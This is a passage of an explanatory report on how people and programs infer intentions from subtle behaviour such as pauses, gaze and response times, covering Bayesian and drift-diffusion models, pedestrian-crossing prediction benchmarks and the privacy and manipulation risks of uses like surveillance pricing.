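# Inferring human intentions from subtle behaviour, and the privacy and manipulation risks

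## What does it mean to infer an intention from behaviour?

Intent inference means estimating, from observed behaviour, what a person means or is about to do. People do it all day, as when a driver reads a pedestrian's glance or a shop assistant reads a frown at a price tag. Computers do it from behavioural signals, which are measurable traces of behaviour such as gaze direction, pauses, typing rhythm or word choice. Two related practices use many of the same signals. Emotion recognition infers feelings from the face, voice, body or text, and attribute inference works out unstated personal facts, such as age, income or illness. All three raise questions of privacy and manipulation, because anyone who can tell what a person is about to do can act before that person does.

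### One pause in three settings

When a pedestrian pauses at the kerb for a second or two, an automated car has to estimate whether they will step out, and the pause alone is little evidence either way. Wang, Ebel and colleagues (2026), in *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations*, describe how people near a crossing often slow down, pause or stop while they judge the distance and speed of oncoming cars, and researchers commonly read this as hesitation. *ACIT* (2025), which presents a program for predicting crossings, shows two hesitant pedestrians, filmed from a car, whose behaviour an earlier program predicted wrongly. One stands at the roadside looking towards the vehicle and stays there, while the other changes direction at an intersection, wavers, and crosses.

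Someone filling in an online form might stop with the cursor over a question. *Predicting respondent difficulty in web surveys* (2020) tested whether mouse movements could reveal which respondents had received the harder version of a question. A form that could detect difficulty might offer those respondents an explanation. *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (2026), a study of when an AI assistant should volunteer help, counted cursor pauses of more than 500 milliseconds as a sign of "hesitation or focused inspection". Hesitation and inspection call for opposite responses, since a person inspecting something closely probably wants to be left alone.

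When a shopper pauses over a "pay" button, the seller may infer doubt and respond with a clearer returns policy or a countdown clock. The *Surveillance Pricing 6(b) Study* (2025), by staff of the US consumer regulator, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), gives a blunter hypothetical example. A visitor to a betting site lingers on the homepage or moves the cursor towards the button that closes the tab. The site then shows a pop-up of popular sporting events to keep the visitor there and get a bet.

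Each system infers roughly the same thing, that the person has not decided yet. The car uses this to protect the pedestrian and the form uses it to help the respondent, but the betting site uses it against the gambler. Greater accuracy would not solve that problem, because detecting the gambler's reluctance more accurately would only help the site time its pop-up better. The setting does not determine how the inference is used either, since an insurer could treat the same pause over the same form as a hint of a false claim.

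### Action, intention, state and trait

A pause can be evidence about a person's next action (she will step off the kerb), the intention behind it (she wants to get to the other side), a passing state (she is tired, undecided or annoyed), or a lasting trait (she is cautious or has poor eyesight). One signal can be used to make several of these inferences at once. *Learning Efficient Representations of Mouse Movements to Predict User Attention* (2020) lists earlier attempts to infer attention, emotional state, age and gender from mouse cursor movements alone.

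Research on pedestrians often conflates intention with action. Rasouli and Kotseruba (2024), in *Diving Deeper Into Pedestrian Behavior Understanding*, found that papers use the terms "intention prediction" and "action prediction" about equally often, and that with few exceptions both mean predicting the action. *NightSteps* (2026) offers night-time video for predicting "crossing intention", but its labels record only whether the pedestrian crossed. Someone who wanted to cross but gave up because a lorry was coming would get the same label as someone who never wanted to cross.

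In the samples that Rasouli and Kotseruba drew from PIE, a widely used collection of traffic videos, 1,285 of 1,834 pedestrians (70%) were labelled as intending to cross, while 499 of 1,781 (28%) actually crossed in front of the car. Part of the gap comes from the definitions, because the intention could be to cross anywhere, but the crossing had to happen in the filming car's path. People also sometimes fail to do what they intend, or find that they cannot. *PSI* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes a pedestrian's general plan to reach the other side, which usually stays fixed throughout an encounter, from the intention to step out now, ahead of a particular car. The driver needs to know the second, which can change from one moment to the next.

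A system can also mistake a temporary state for a lasting trait. *Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that infers people's motives from several days of screenshots. It observed one participant only during her spring break, and she found that several of its statements fitted her that week but did not match her view of herself. If the system had recorded them as traits, it would have continued to misdescribe her after she returned to her studies.

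Recital 18 of the EU AI Act puts systems that infer "emotions or intentions" from biometric data (measurements of the body) into a single category, emotion recognition. The category excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue, so it does not cover a system that detects when a pilot is drowsy.

### What counts as the right answer

Scoring an inference requires a correct answer to compare it with, which researchers call the ground truth. If the inference is about a person's next action, such as whether a pedestrian will cross the road or a shopper will pay, the answer is often available within seconds. Someone still has to decide which road counts and how soon the pedestrian must cross it, but after that a camera or a sales record can show whether the action happened.

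Rasouli and Kotseruba describe an intention as a state of mind that "cannot be observed directly". The same is true of emotions and most of what people mean by personality, although some lasting facts about a person, such as age, are documented. Researchers therefore use a substitute for direct observation, usually the judgement of onlookers or the person's own report.

For PIE, viewers watched clips and indicated whether the pedestrian wanted to cross, and the average of their answers became the label. Rasouli and Kotseruba caution that such labels are "not ground truth per se". A program that matched them perfectly would reproduce the viewers' guesses, including their mistakes. Viewers also disagree with each other. Jing and colleagues recruited 74 licensed drivers and had between 9 and 24 of them mark each of 196 short encounters, frame by frame, as "cross", "not cross" or "not sure".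 The annotators all agreed at some moments but split two or three ways over the same person at others.

A person's own report is more direct evidence of their mental state than an onlooker's judgement. In *From Gaze to Guidance*, Danry, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) gave 36 readers glasses that tracked their eyes, and an AI assistant used the gaze record to infer where each reader had struggled. Readers rated the accuracy of its accounts at 5.5 out of 7, compared with 4.3 for accounts based on the text alone. Several also complained that the assistant had mistaken rereading for confusion, and one said it had flagged "the parts I understood the best". An onlooker watching the same eye movements could hardly have caught that mistake.

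Yet people can be wrong about their own motives. Participants in Zhao and colleagues' study rated the accuracy of the inferred motives at 1.30 on average, on a scale from −3 to +3. Some said the statements told them something about themselves that they had never put into words. This makes the system appealing, but it also makes the score harder to interpret, because agreeing with a new claim about oneself is weaker evidence than recognising something one already knew. The claim may even influence how people see themselves when they rate it. When the system set one man's cooking with friends against his research, he wondered for a while whether he had a problem before rejecting the judgement.

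### How to read an accuracy figure

In an invented example, 1,000 pedestrians stop near a kerb and 100 of them then step out. The base rate, meaning how common the outcome is before looking at any signal, is 10%. A program flags the people it predicts will step out.

| | Stepped out | Stayed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

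The 90 people who stayed although the program flagged them are false positives, and the 20 who stepped out unflagged are false negatives. Precision is the share of flags that were right, 80 out of 170, or 47%. Recall is the share of actual crossers that the program caught, 80 out of 100, or 80%. The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which gives 0.59 here, and it falls sharply if either is poor. Accuracy is the share of all answers that were right, 890 out of 1,000, or 89%. It is misleading here because a program that never flagged anybody would score 90%.

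Most programs give each person a score, and a designer chooses the threshold above which a person is flagged. A lower threshold catches more crossers but also raises more false alarms. AUC ("area under the curve") summarises performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that a randomly chosen crosser gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person who stayed, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 means every crosser scored higher than everyone who stayed.

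Unlike AUC, precision depends heavily on the base rate. If the same program is used on a street where only 10 people in 1,000 step out, it still catches 80% of them, or 8 people, and still wrongly flags 10% of the rest, or 99 people. Precision drops from 47% to about 7%. By Bayes' rule, the rarer the intention, the larger the share of flagged people who do not have it.

Published results need the same care. Rasouli and Kotseruba tested four programs at estimating intention on PIE, where the possible answers were "intends to cross", "does not intend to cross" and "unsure". The most accurate program scored 0.76. But 4,881 of the 6,472 test samples were labelled "intends to cross", so a program that always gave that answer would have scored 0.75, and two of the four did worse than that. The problem is clearer in balanced accuracy, which averages the recall for each possible answer. The most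 accurate program had a balanced accuracy of 0.41, while always answering "intends to cross" would give 0.33.

No single figure can show which error is worse. If a car slows for someone who stays put, it loses a few seconds, but if it fails to anticipate someone stepping out, it may kill them. When an employer wrongly flags a worker as hostile, the worker suffers the consequences of the false positive.

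### Collecting, inferring, sharing and acting

This technology involves four steps, which different people may carry out: collecting a signal, inferring something from it, possibly storing or sharing the inference, and acting on it. Arguments about the technology often treat these steps as one.

*Your Data, Their Profit* (Hedges, 2026), written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee by a former chief data officer of Visa, describes websites recording how long a shopper lingers on a page, how many products she compares and what she abandons in her cart. Firms use these records to infer how much she is willing to pay, then sell that estimate to retailers and advertisers, whose software can adjust the price she sees. Hedges calls the estimate a "signal", but this report uses the word for the raw trace. He counted 3,143 US patent applications in this area by 23 companies between 2015 and 2025.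 Applications for collecting and analysing behaviour outnumbered those for setting prices by roughly ten to one.

Patents are better evidence of what companies want to do than of what they do, and Hedges grants that the scale of the practice is hard to judge from outside. The regulator's evidence is also limited. FTC staff worked from the documents of six intermediary firms, and according to the FTC's announcement of the findings, the examples are hypothetical to protect the firms' confidential information. From these documents, the staff found that a shopper's behaviour in an app or at an in-store kiosk could influence the promotions she sees days, weeks or even months later. By then, her momentary hesitation has been stored in a profile, but a car can brake for a hesitant pedestrian without recording who hesitated. Objections to storing and sharing such information often rest on contextual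 integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's view that privacy is kept when information flows according to the norms of the setting it came from.

A system can also infer correctly where someone needs help and still act on that inference badly. Danry and colleagues found this by accident in early trials, when their assistant interrupted people while they were reading. This annoyed them even when the assistant was right about where they were stuck. The researchers moved the help to the end of the passage and instructed the assistant to check with the reader before explaining anything. With this version, readers answered 96% of factual questions correctly, compared with 89% with the assistant that had only the text, but two tests of deeper learning showed no reliable gain.

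### Why the subject has grown

Until recently most of these signals went unrecorded, but that has changed in cars. Since 7 July 2026 all new cars and vans in the EU must have emergency brakes that detect pedestrians and a system that warns a distracted driver, according to the European Commission's *Safer cars, safer roads* (2026). The French government's information site Service-Public describes the warning system as a camera behind the steering wheel. The rule lets manufacturers choose the technology, as Collision Repair Mag's *Eyes On* points out, but the system must detect when a driver has looked away for too long, with a limit of at most 6 seconds at lower speeds and 3.5 seconds from 50 km/h.

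Eye tracking is now built into wearable devices. Designers of virtual and augmented reality systems combine gaze with speech and pointing to work out which object a user means. The glasses in the reading study had one camera facing outwards and two facing the eyes, and the software sent a picture to a general-purpose language model every half second. A few years earlier, each kind of behaviour would have needed its own purpose-built program.

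Assistants on ordinary computers need no new sensors. Some chatbots keep a memory of past conversations. Zhao and colleagues built a system that takes screenshots as a person types and clicks, then looks for patterns across days. After at least four days, one participant said a therapist would have needed several meetings to reach one of the system's statements about them.

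## How does a program turn a glance or a pause into a probability?

A camera records a glance as a set of coordinates and a time. To infer from these that someone will probably cross the road, a program needs a model of how people behave when they want to cross and when they don't. One way to provide this is to assume that people act more or less sensibly to reach their goals, then reason backwards from their actions to the goal that would explain them. Psychologists call this inverse planning because it reverses planning, which goes from a goal to actions.

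*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) begins with a woman who walks down a street, pauses, turns and runs in the opposite direction. She may be moving erratically, may have changed her mind, or may have just posted a letter and be rushing to her next errand. Their 2005 paper, *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, had already proposed the mathematics for such guesses. They relate this mathematics to inverse reinforcement learning, which they trace to a 2000 paper by Ng and Russell. Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for the behaviour that earns the most reward, while the inverse version starts from the behaviour and searches for rewards that would explain it.

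### From actions back to goals

The backward step is Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". A program works out the right-hand side for every goal it considers, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. P(goal), called the prior, can simply be the goal's base rate. P(actions | goal) is the probability that someone with that goal would act this way, and it requires a theory of behaviour. Baker and colleagues used what is often called the noisy-rationality model:

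P(action | goal) ∝ exp(β × value of the action for that goal)

In the mazes, an action had a high value if it left a short walk to the goal. The number β (beta) sets how reliably people pick the best action. At β = 0 they act at random, and when β is high they almost always take the best route.

β also determines how much a program can conclude from a single movement. Suppose that stepping to the kerb is worth one unit more than hanging back to a person who wants to cross, and one unit less to a person who doesn't. With β = 2, the first person steps forward 88% of the time and the second 12%, so a step is about 7.4 times as likely from someone who wants to cross. With β = 1 the ratio drops to 2.7, and with β = 0 the step is no evidence at all. A low β would suit a toddler, whose movements are a poor guide to where she is going.

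To see whether people reason like this, Baker and colleagues showed 16 volunteers animations of a dot moving through a maze with three marked goals. They told the volunteers that the dot was an alien, paused the animation partway and asked how likely each goal was. In some mazes the dot walked around a solid wall, and at first the volunteers thought two goals on the far side were about equally likely. In others the dot took the same path even though the wall had a gap. The volunteers then thought one of those goals was much less likely, because the dot had ignored a shortcut to it.

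The version of the model that best matched the volunteers' ratings allowed the dot's goal to change along the way. A simpler rule, that the dot's goal is whatever it last moved towards, matched them less well. This is good evidence about how people read movement in a simple maze with lettered goals, but weaker evidence that such readings are correct on a real street, where the possible goals are unmarked.

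### A pedestrian in odds

Bayes' rule is easiest to follow in odds. In an invented example, 30% of the people who stand at a certain spot cross in front of the car, so the odds that a pedestrian there will cross start at 3 to 7. She glances at the car. If a glance is three times as likely from someone who will cross as from someone who won't, the odds become 9 to 7, a probability of 56%. Then she steps to the kerb, which is seven times as likely from someone who will cross as from someone who won't. The odds become 63 to 7, or 9 to 1, a probability of 90%.

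If she is instead standing at a bus stop halfway down the block, where only 5% of people cross, the odds start at 1 to 19. The same glance and step raise them to 21 to 19, a probability of 0.53. A car that brakes at 0.9 but not at 0.53 is therefore responding partly to her behaviour and partly to how often other people have crossed at that spot.

Multiplying three by seven also assumes that the two cues are independent once we know whether she will cross. That is doubtful, because people who walk up to a kerb tend to look at the traffic whatever they plan to do. Suppose that among people who step to the kerb, 90% of those who will cross glance at the car, and 75% of those who won't cross do too. Within this group, a glance is only 1.2 times as likely from someone who will cross as from someone who won't, so the two cues together multiply the odds by 8.4 instead of 21.

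| Prior | Treatment of the two cues | Odds multiplied by | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | Independent | 21 | 0.90 |
| 0.30 | Overlapping | 8.4 | 0.78 |
| 0.05 | Independent | 21 | 0.53 |
| 0.05 | Overlapping | 8.4 | 0.31 |

A turned head, a shifted gaze and a leaning body often occur together, so the evidence they provide overlaps. A program that ignores this overlap counts some of the evidence twice and produces a probability too close to 0 or 1. Adding more cues can make the error worse.

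### Why hesitation carries information

A pause needs a different theory, because it is the absence of an action. The usual one is the drift-diffusion model, which psychologists first used for perception and memory and later for choices between goods. In this model, a shopper deciding whether to buy something keeps a running total of evidence, which starts at zero. The total moves up and down at random but drifts at an average rate v, which represents how much more she values buying than not buying. She says yes when the total reaches a barrier at +a and no when it reaches one at −a. The distance a measures her caution, since a cautious person waits for more evidence.

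If we code yes as +1 and no as −1, and set the size of the random noise to one, the model gives three results:

- mean choice = tanh(av)
- mean time = (a/v) × tanh(av), or a² if v is zero
- mean choice ÷ mean time = v/a

The function tanh runs from −1 to +1 and flattens out at both ends. Because of that flattening, choices reveal less and less as preferences grow stronger. With a = 1:

| Strength of preference, v | Share who say yes | Mean choice | Mean time | Choice ÷ time |
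|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 | 0.76 | 1 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.96 | 0.48 | 2 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 1.00 | 0.25 | 4 |

The preference doubles between the last two rows. The share of yeses changes so little that a seller might need a hundred offers to notice, but the mean time falls by almost half.

Even one decision can be revealing. Suppose half of a shop's visitors are indifferent to a product (v = 0) and half are keen (v = 2), that a = 1, and that one unit of time lasts four seconds. If we know only that a visitor said yes, the probability that she is keen rises from 50% to 66%. If we also know that she took one second, the probability is 82%, and if she took eight seconds, it is 12%. A slow yes therefore makes it less likely that she is keen, although a yes with unknown timing makes it more likely. A seller could conclude from the slow yes that a slightly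 higher price would have led her to say no. An assistant whose user is that slow to accept a suggestion might do better to offer an alternative.

In this model, a person with a given v takes equally long on average to say yes and to say no. The program can therefore use the time to infer how strong a preference is, but it still needs the choice to infer the preference's direction.

In this model, the chance of a yes is 1/(1 + exp(−2av)). This is the noisy-rationality formula with β = 2a, so β rises with the amount of evidence a person demands before deciding. Someone who demands more evidence takes longer to decide and makes fewer apparent mistakes.

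### What people read from each other's pauses

Frydman and Krajbich (2022) tested whether people make this inference without being taught to in *Using Response Times to Infer Others' Private Information*. They put 72 students into groups of eight and paid them a dollar for each correct guess about which of two states, A or B, the computer had chosen. The students guessed in turn, each after receiving a private clue that was right two times in three and seeing all earlier guesses in their group. In half the rounds, they could also see how long each earlier player had taken.

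Students who went along with the majority took 1.9 seconds on average when their own clue agreed with it and 3.9 seconds when it didn't. Their guesses were the same in both cases, so only the timing revealed their private clues. The next players used this information. When a player's clue conflicted with the previous guess, she stuck to her clue 65.5% of the time if that guess had been slow and 33.1% if it had been fast. When the times were hidden, the figures were 42.7% and 38.0%. Seeing the times did not reliably raise earnings overall, but it did in rounds where the first two players both had wrong clues.

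People who bargain have a reason to exploit each other's hesitation. Konovalov and Krajbich (2023), in *Decision Times Reveal Private Information in Strategic Settings*, had sellers name a price for an item whose value to the buyer only the buyer knew. If the buyer refused, the seller could make one more offer, but both sides' profits would be reduced. Buyers took longer to refuse a price that would have left them a good profit. A buyer who valued the item at 60 refused a price of 40 more slowly on average than one who valued it at 50. When sellers could see these times, they asked slow refusers for a higher second price than fast ones. In a survey of 179 people who bargain, nearly half reported paying attention to the timing of offers.

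### Programs that learn from response times

Li and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, built the same inference into software. A preference-based bandit is a program that learns what someone likes by repeatedly asking them to choose between two options, using earlier answers to select each question. Their main example is an online shop that shows one product at a time, which the shopper can buy or skip. Most people skip nearly everything, so a record of skips cannot separate products a shopper dislikes from products she almost bought. Timing the skips can help separate them, because a slow skip suggests that she considered buying.

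Their method rests on the third result above. For each question, the program divides the person's average choice by their average decision time to estimate v/a, then fits a straight-line relation between those estimates and the features of the options. The researchers tested this by fitting the model to each participant in three existing collections of human choices and response times, then simulating how well the program would have done with a fixed amount of the participant's time. On all three collections, it picked the wrong favourite less often than a version that used choices alone. The gain came from questions on which people had strong preferences. When people were nearly indifferent, the decision times added little but did not make the results worse.

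So a seller doesn't always learn more from timing than from the choice itself. Timing is most useful when nearly all the answers are the same, as in a shop where almost everyone skips. When people are torn, their choices vary from one occasion to the next, and that variation already shows how weak the preference is.

Later work has turned to training AI models, where people compare pairs of answers or images and a program learns a score from their choices. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, proved that for linear scores, the error of a method that uses only choices grows exponentially with the strength of the preferences, but grows much more slowly when the method also uses response times. They also found that response times improved results in tests on image preferences, using partly synthetic data. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust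 Preference Modeling* (2026) gives a related proof that choices alone are not always enough for a model to adapt to a new person from a few examples, and that adding response times removes this obstacle.

Labellers also disagree with each other, and Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) address this in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*. Suppose two people mildly prefer answer A (v = 1 each) and a third strongly prefers answer B (v = −4), all with a = 1. About 59% of their choices will favour A, although their average preference favours B. If the data are anonymous and each person answers only once, the average preference can't be recovered from choices alone, however many are collected. The researchers' method weights each choice by how quickly the person made it, and they proved that it finds the true average with enough data. On real choices between a smaller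 reward sooner and a larger one later, it performed almost as well as a version that was given the barrier in advance, while the choice-only method stopped improving at a fixed error.

The proof assumes that everyone has the same barrier a, and ordinary people surely don't. A cautious person with a = 2 and a strong preference of v = 2 takes 1.0 unit of time on average, as does an indifferent person with a = 1. Anyone who assumes a common barrier will mistake the first for the second. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by comparing times only within a group of similar decisions, such as those of one annotator, and by using only their order. With simulated response times, the method matched a choice-only method while using 61% to 83% as much data. For language models, though, the paper measured the strength of a preference by how far annotators agreed, so that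 result does not show that timing works on text. One likely difficulty, as Sawarni and colleagues point out, is that the time needed to read a text depends on the text.

Echenique and colleagues report that the standard datasets for training language models on human preferences do not yet include response times. Collecting them would be easy. According to *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025), even experiments not designed to study timing have time stamps that researchers can use to recover response times. Any website that logs when a page opened and when the visitor clicked has much the same record.

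### Networks that never mention a goal

Many programs can predict behaviour without having to represent what the person wants. A neural network trained end to end takes in video or a log of clicks and outputs a probability. Training adjusts its weights until its outputs match the labels in the training data. A network trained on video of pedestrians, for example, learns that certain postures in certain places tend to come before a pedestrian crosses the road.

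With a network, nobody has to specify how strongly a glance counts as evidence, and with enough examples it can learn that glances and steps provide overlapping evidence. An explicit model is only as good as the likelihoods someone puts into it, but an engineer can inspect its prior and change it when the car moves to a quieter street. The network's base rate comes from its training data and is mixed in with everything else it learned. The explicit model can also handle the gap in the wall, because it recomputes the best route to each goal and revises its estimate, even if no example ever contained such a gap. A network that had only seen solid walls might well treat the detour as it always had.

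*Context-Aware Pedestrian Intention Prediction with Evidence Accumulation for Autonomous Vehicles* (Azarmi, 2025) combines the two approaches. It uses deep networks to analyse the street scene and a mechanism modelled on drift-diffusion to accumulate evidence of a crossing over time. The thesis reports earlier and steadier predictions as a result. This accumulation happens in the car's software and need not follow the pedestrian's own deliberation.

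### Where the reasoning goes wrong

Baker and colleagues call the inference "ill-posed", meaning that the observations fit more than one answer. In their example of the woman in the street, a model with one fixed goal can explain her turn only by giving her a low β, which treats her as erratic. A model that allows goals to change can explain it as a change of mind, and one that allows subgoals can explain it as a finished errand. All of these explanations fit what she did, so the prior decides between them. Language models that infer motives face the same problem, but without an explicit prior. Zhao and colleagues give the example of someone juggling administrative tasks, which suggests that she takes on too much when considered with her offers of extra work for her lab, but "productive procrastination" when considered with a pile of unfinished urgent tasks.

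Noisy rationality also treats mistakes as random scatter around the best action, but people often err in a consistent direction. In Frydman and Krajbich's game, the standard theory says a player should ignore her own clue once the earlier guesses against it outnumber those for it by two. Players still followed it about half the time. A program that assumed textbook rationality would have wrongly concluded that guesses from that point on revealed nothing about the players' clues. A program can also be wrong about what people believe. The maze model assumes that the walker can see the whole maze, but a pedestrian may step out because she hasn't noticed the car. A program that assumes she has seen it may predict that she will stop. Lowering β would make that prediction less certain without correcting the assumption behind it.

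A person may take a long time to decide because the options are close or because she is being careful. In Frydman and Krajbich's data, slower guesses were less often correct, which points to close options more than to care. But Krajbich cautioned that for some decisions a longer wait may reflect more thought, and that researchers still have to work out when speed means confidence and when it means thoughtlessness (Medical Xpress, 2021).

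People who know that someone is timing them may change their timing. In the guessing game they didn't, but they had no reason to, since nobody's earnings depended on what others inferred. In the bargaining experiment, buyers could lose money by hesitating. In the second half of the live sessions, buyers who knew that sellers could see their timing answered faster than those whose timing stayed hidden. They could hurry only so much without risking more mistakes, so their times still reflected how good the offer was. But when Konovalov and Krajbich made the timing visible from the start, buyers did not hurry and sellers did not adjust their prices to it. The researchers suggest that people may first have to learn to pay attention to timing.

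## How well can driverless cars tell who is about to cross the road?

Most pedestrians want drivers to know what they are about to do, unlike the buyers in the bargaining experiment, who had a reason to hide their hesitation. It is also quick to check whether a pedestrian crossed, so crossing prediction should be one of the easier kinds of intent inference to test. The best programs of 2025 and 2026 are right about nine times in ten on two standard tests, but those tests include many people who were never likely to cross.

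### From video to a probability

A typical program uses half a second of video to predict whether a pedestrian will start to cross one to two seconds later. *Adaptive Cross-Modal Fusion with Sparse Attention for Pedestrian Crossing Intention Prediction* (Rahman, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent example, ADAPT, which uses 16 frames from a forward-facing camera.

Software first draws a box around the pedestrian in each frame. The box's movement shows where the person is heading, although the car's motion also shifts the box. Other software estimates the positions of 17 points on the body, which give the person's posture and roughly which way they are facing. ADAPT also uses two maps of the scene, one marking the road, vehicles and other parts of the picture, and the other estimating how far away everything is. The last input is the car's speed. A network combines these inputs into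 a probability that the person will cross, and 0.5 or more counts as a prediction that they will.

At 50 km/h a car travels about 14 metres every second, so it moves about 25 centimetres during ADAPT's 17 milliseconds of computing. Each extra second of warning gives it about 14 more metres in which to react.

### Three collections of street video

Most published accuracy figures come from a few collections of video filmed from cars. JAAD has 346 clips from North America and Eastern Europe, and PIE has six hours of driving in Toronto. In both, an action label records whether the pedestrian crossed in front of the filming car. Researchers use two versions of JAAD. JAAD-behaviour has 648 pedestrians, most of whom cross, and JAAD-all adds everyone else visible in the clips, most of whom don't cross.

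PSI contains 196 encounters in which the car and the pedestrian would have collided if both had kept their speed and direction. Jing and colleagues drew these at random from just over 3,000 such encounters in recordings of 1.4 million miles of ordinary driving. The recordings came from 110 people who had cameras in their own cars for a year, and included more than 70,000 encounters with pedestrians in total.

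Each dataset defines "intention" differently. JAAD's annotators marked every bystander as not intending to cross and everyone else as intending to, so the label mostly records who seemed relevant to the driver. Rasouli and Kotseruba considered these labels too biased to use. PIE's labels average viewers' guesses about whether a pedestrian wanted to cross anywhere, while PSI's cover only whether the pedestrian intended to cross in front of the approaching car before it arrived.

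For PSI, Jing and colleagues measured disagreement as the share of annotators who did not choose the most popular answer. It averaged less than 20% in over 58% of the scenes, so people usually interpreted the pedestrian's behaviour the same way. But in more than 30% of cases it rose above 50% at some point, so none of the three possible answers had a majority and there was no agreed answer for a program to match.

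Predicting intention and predicting action are also different problems for a program. Rasouli and Kotseruba trained one program, PedFormer, to predict both on PIE. It got both right for 63% of samples, only the action right for 23%, and only the intention right for 11%. Programs that relied on detailed pictures of the pedestrian tended to do better at predicting intention, while those that relied on movement did better at predicting action.

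### Accuracy one to three seconds ahead

In *Multi-Context Fusion Transformer for Pedestrian Crossing Intention Prediction in Urban Environments*, Li, Zhong and Müller (2025) used a program called MFT to predict whether pedestrians would actually cross, and tested it at two distances into the future. The table compares the accuracy of MFT and ADAPT with the score for always giving the more common answer. That score is based on the numbers of pedestrians in each collection, so it may be slightly different for the test samples.

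| Collection | Pedestrians who cross | Always the more common answer | MFT, 1–2 s ahead | MFT, 2–3 s ahead | ADAPT, 1–2 s ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JAAD-behaviour | 402 of 648 (62%) | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| JAAD-all | 490 of 2,580 (19%) | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| PIE | 512 of 1,842 (28%) | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.92 |

Both programs make about a third fewer errors on JAAD-behaviour than always giving the more common answer would, and between half and three-quarters fewer on the other two. Newer programs are not always better. For example, Li and colleagues list an accuracy of 0.94 on PIE for an earlier program, Faster-PCPNet.

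Accuracy can hide the errors that matter most. On JAAD-all, MFT's accuracy drops by only 0.05 when it predicts two to three seconds ahead, but its recall drops from 0.99 to 0.69. It therefore misses nearly one crosser in three, up from one in a hundred. These misses barely affect accuracy because four out of five people in the collection never cross.

Predictions about the same person also change from moment to moment. PedFormer's average accuracy per pedestrian on PIE was 0.91. That fell to 0.80 when Rasouli and Kotseruba counted a pedestrian as correctly predicted only if every successive prediction about that person was right. A car that acted on every change would repeatedly apply and release its brakes.

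On PSI, the program has to estimate the pedestrian's intention at that moment, so it gives no extra seconds of warning. Jing and colleagues' own best program reached an accuracy of 0.63. *Pedestrian Crossing Intent Prediction via Psychological Features and Transformer Fusion* (Ashayer, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that reached 0.88 on the first version of PSI, which has 110 videos, but 0.73 on the second, which has 204 and is more varied. The reported precision and recall imply that about 60% of the test samples in each version are crossers, so always answering "cross" on the second version would give an F1 score of about 0.74. The program scored 0.78.

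### How much comes from subtle behaviour

Li and colleagues retrained MFT without some of its inputs, which provides the most direct evidence here of what such programs need. The "behaviour" inputs were whether the person was standing or walking, their direction, whether they were looking at the car, and any hand gestures, plus nods in JAAD. The "surroundings" inputs included traffic lights, crosswalks, signs and the number of lanes.

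| Inputs | JAAD-behaviour | JAAD-all | PIE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Without behaviour | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Without surroundings | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Without the car's motion | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Position in the picture only | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.75 |

Including the behaviour inputs raised accuracy by 0.02 to 0.06. Even that overstates the value of glances and gestures, because the test did not separate gaze from walking towards the road, which is not subtle. On PIE, AUC was higher without the behaviour inputs (0.93) than with them (0.89). The inputs also came from the collections' human annotations, whereas a real car would have to work out for itself whether someone was looking at it, and would sometimes be wrong.

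The car's motion matters most on PIE because people cross in front of cars that have stopped, sometimes after the driver has seen them and given way. In Rasouli and Kotseruba's test samples, 79% of pedestrians crossed when the car was stationary and 4% when it was going faster than 30 km/h. A program that learns this pattern from human driving can score well without using any information about the pedestrian. Such a program is less useful to a driverless car that is still deciding whether to stop, because the car's speed then depends on the prediction.

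Li and colleagues examined how MFT weighted its inputs in individual scenes. When one pedestrian stood still in front of a crosswalk and made eye contact with the driver, MFT correctly predicted a crossing, with 74.5% of its attention weight on the surroundings and 9.4% on behaviour. For a woman walking towards a crosswalk, the surroundings received 80.4%. But most of the weight went to position for a pedestrian walking along the roadside, and on PIE as a whole one part of the network gave behaviour 47%. Attention weights are only a rough guide to what causes a prediction, so the tests that removed inputs are stronger evidence.

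Ashayer and colleagues gave their program a separate input for gaze, head orientation and hesitation. Removing it lowered the F1 score on the first version of the PSI dataset from 0.90 to 0.88, while removing the traffic situation lowered it to 0.75. But the program took gaze and hesitation from descriptions written by the people who annotated the encounters, rather than detecting them in the video. The situation input also contained text from these annotators. An annotator who writes that a pedestrian "hesitates" has already done the difficult part of the inference. The same annotators judged whether the pedestrian meant to cross, so their descriptions may also contain clues to the answer.

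People explain crossings largely by context too. In *Can Reasons Help Improve Pedestrian Intent Estimation?* (Khindkar, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2024), five professional annotators chose reasons for the intention of every pedestrian in PIE. Of the 14 reasons available for people who wanted to cross, most concerned traffic lights, gaps in traffic, the speed of vehicles or other people waiting. Only one described a gesture, signalling to the car to stop. The annotators had to choose from a list, but they never used the option to pick "other".

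Subtle cues may still be decisive when context doesn't settle whether someone will cross. In one PSI encounter, annotators judged from a pedestrian's gesture and eye contact with the driver that the pedestrian would cross. Rasouli and Kotseruba found that standing pedestrians were harder to predict than walking ones, and 78% of the PIE samples labelled "unsure" showed people who were mostly standing. Someone standing still at a kerb provides little movement to go on, so where they look may be the best evidence available. An average over thousands of easier cases would barely show the value of gaze.

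### Programs on unfamiliar streets

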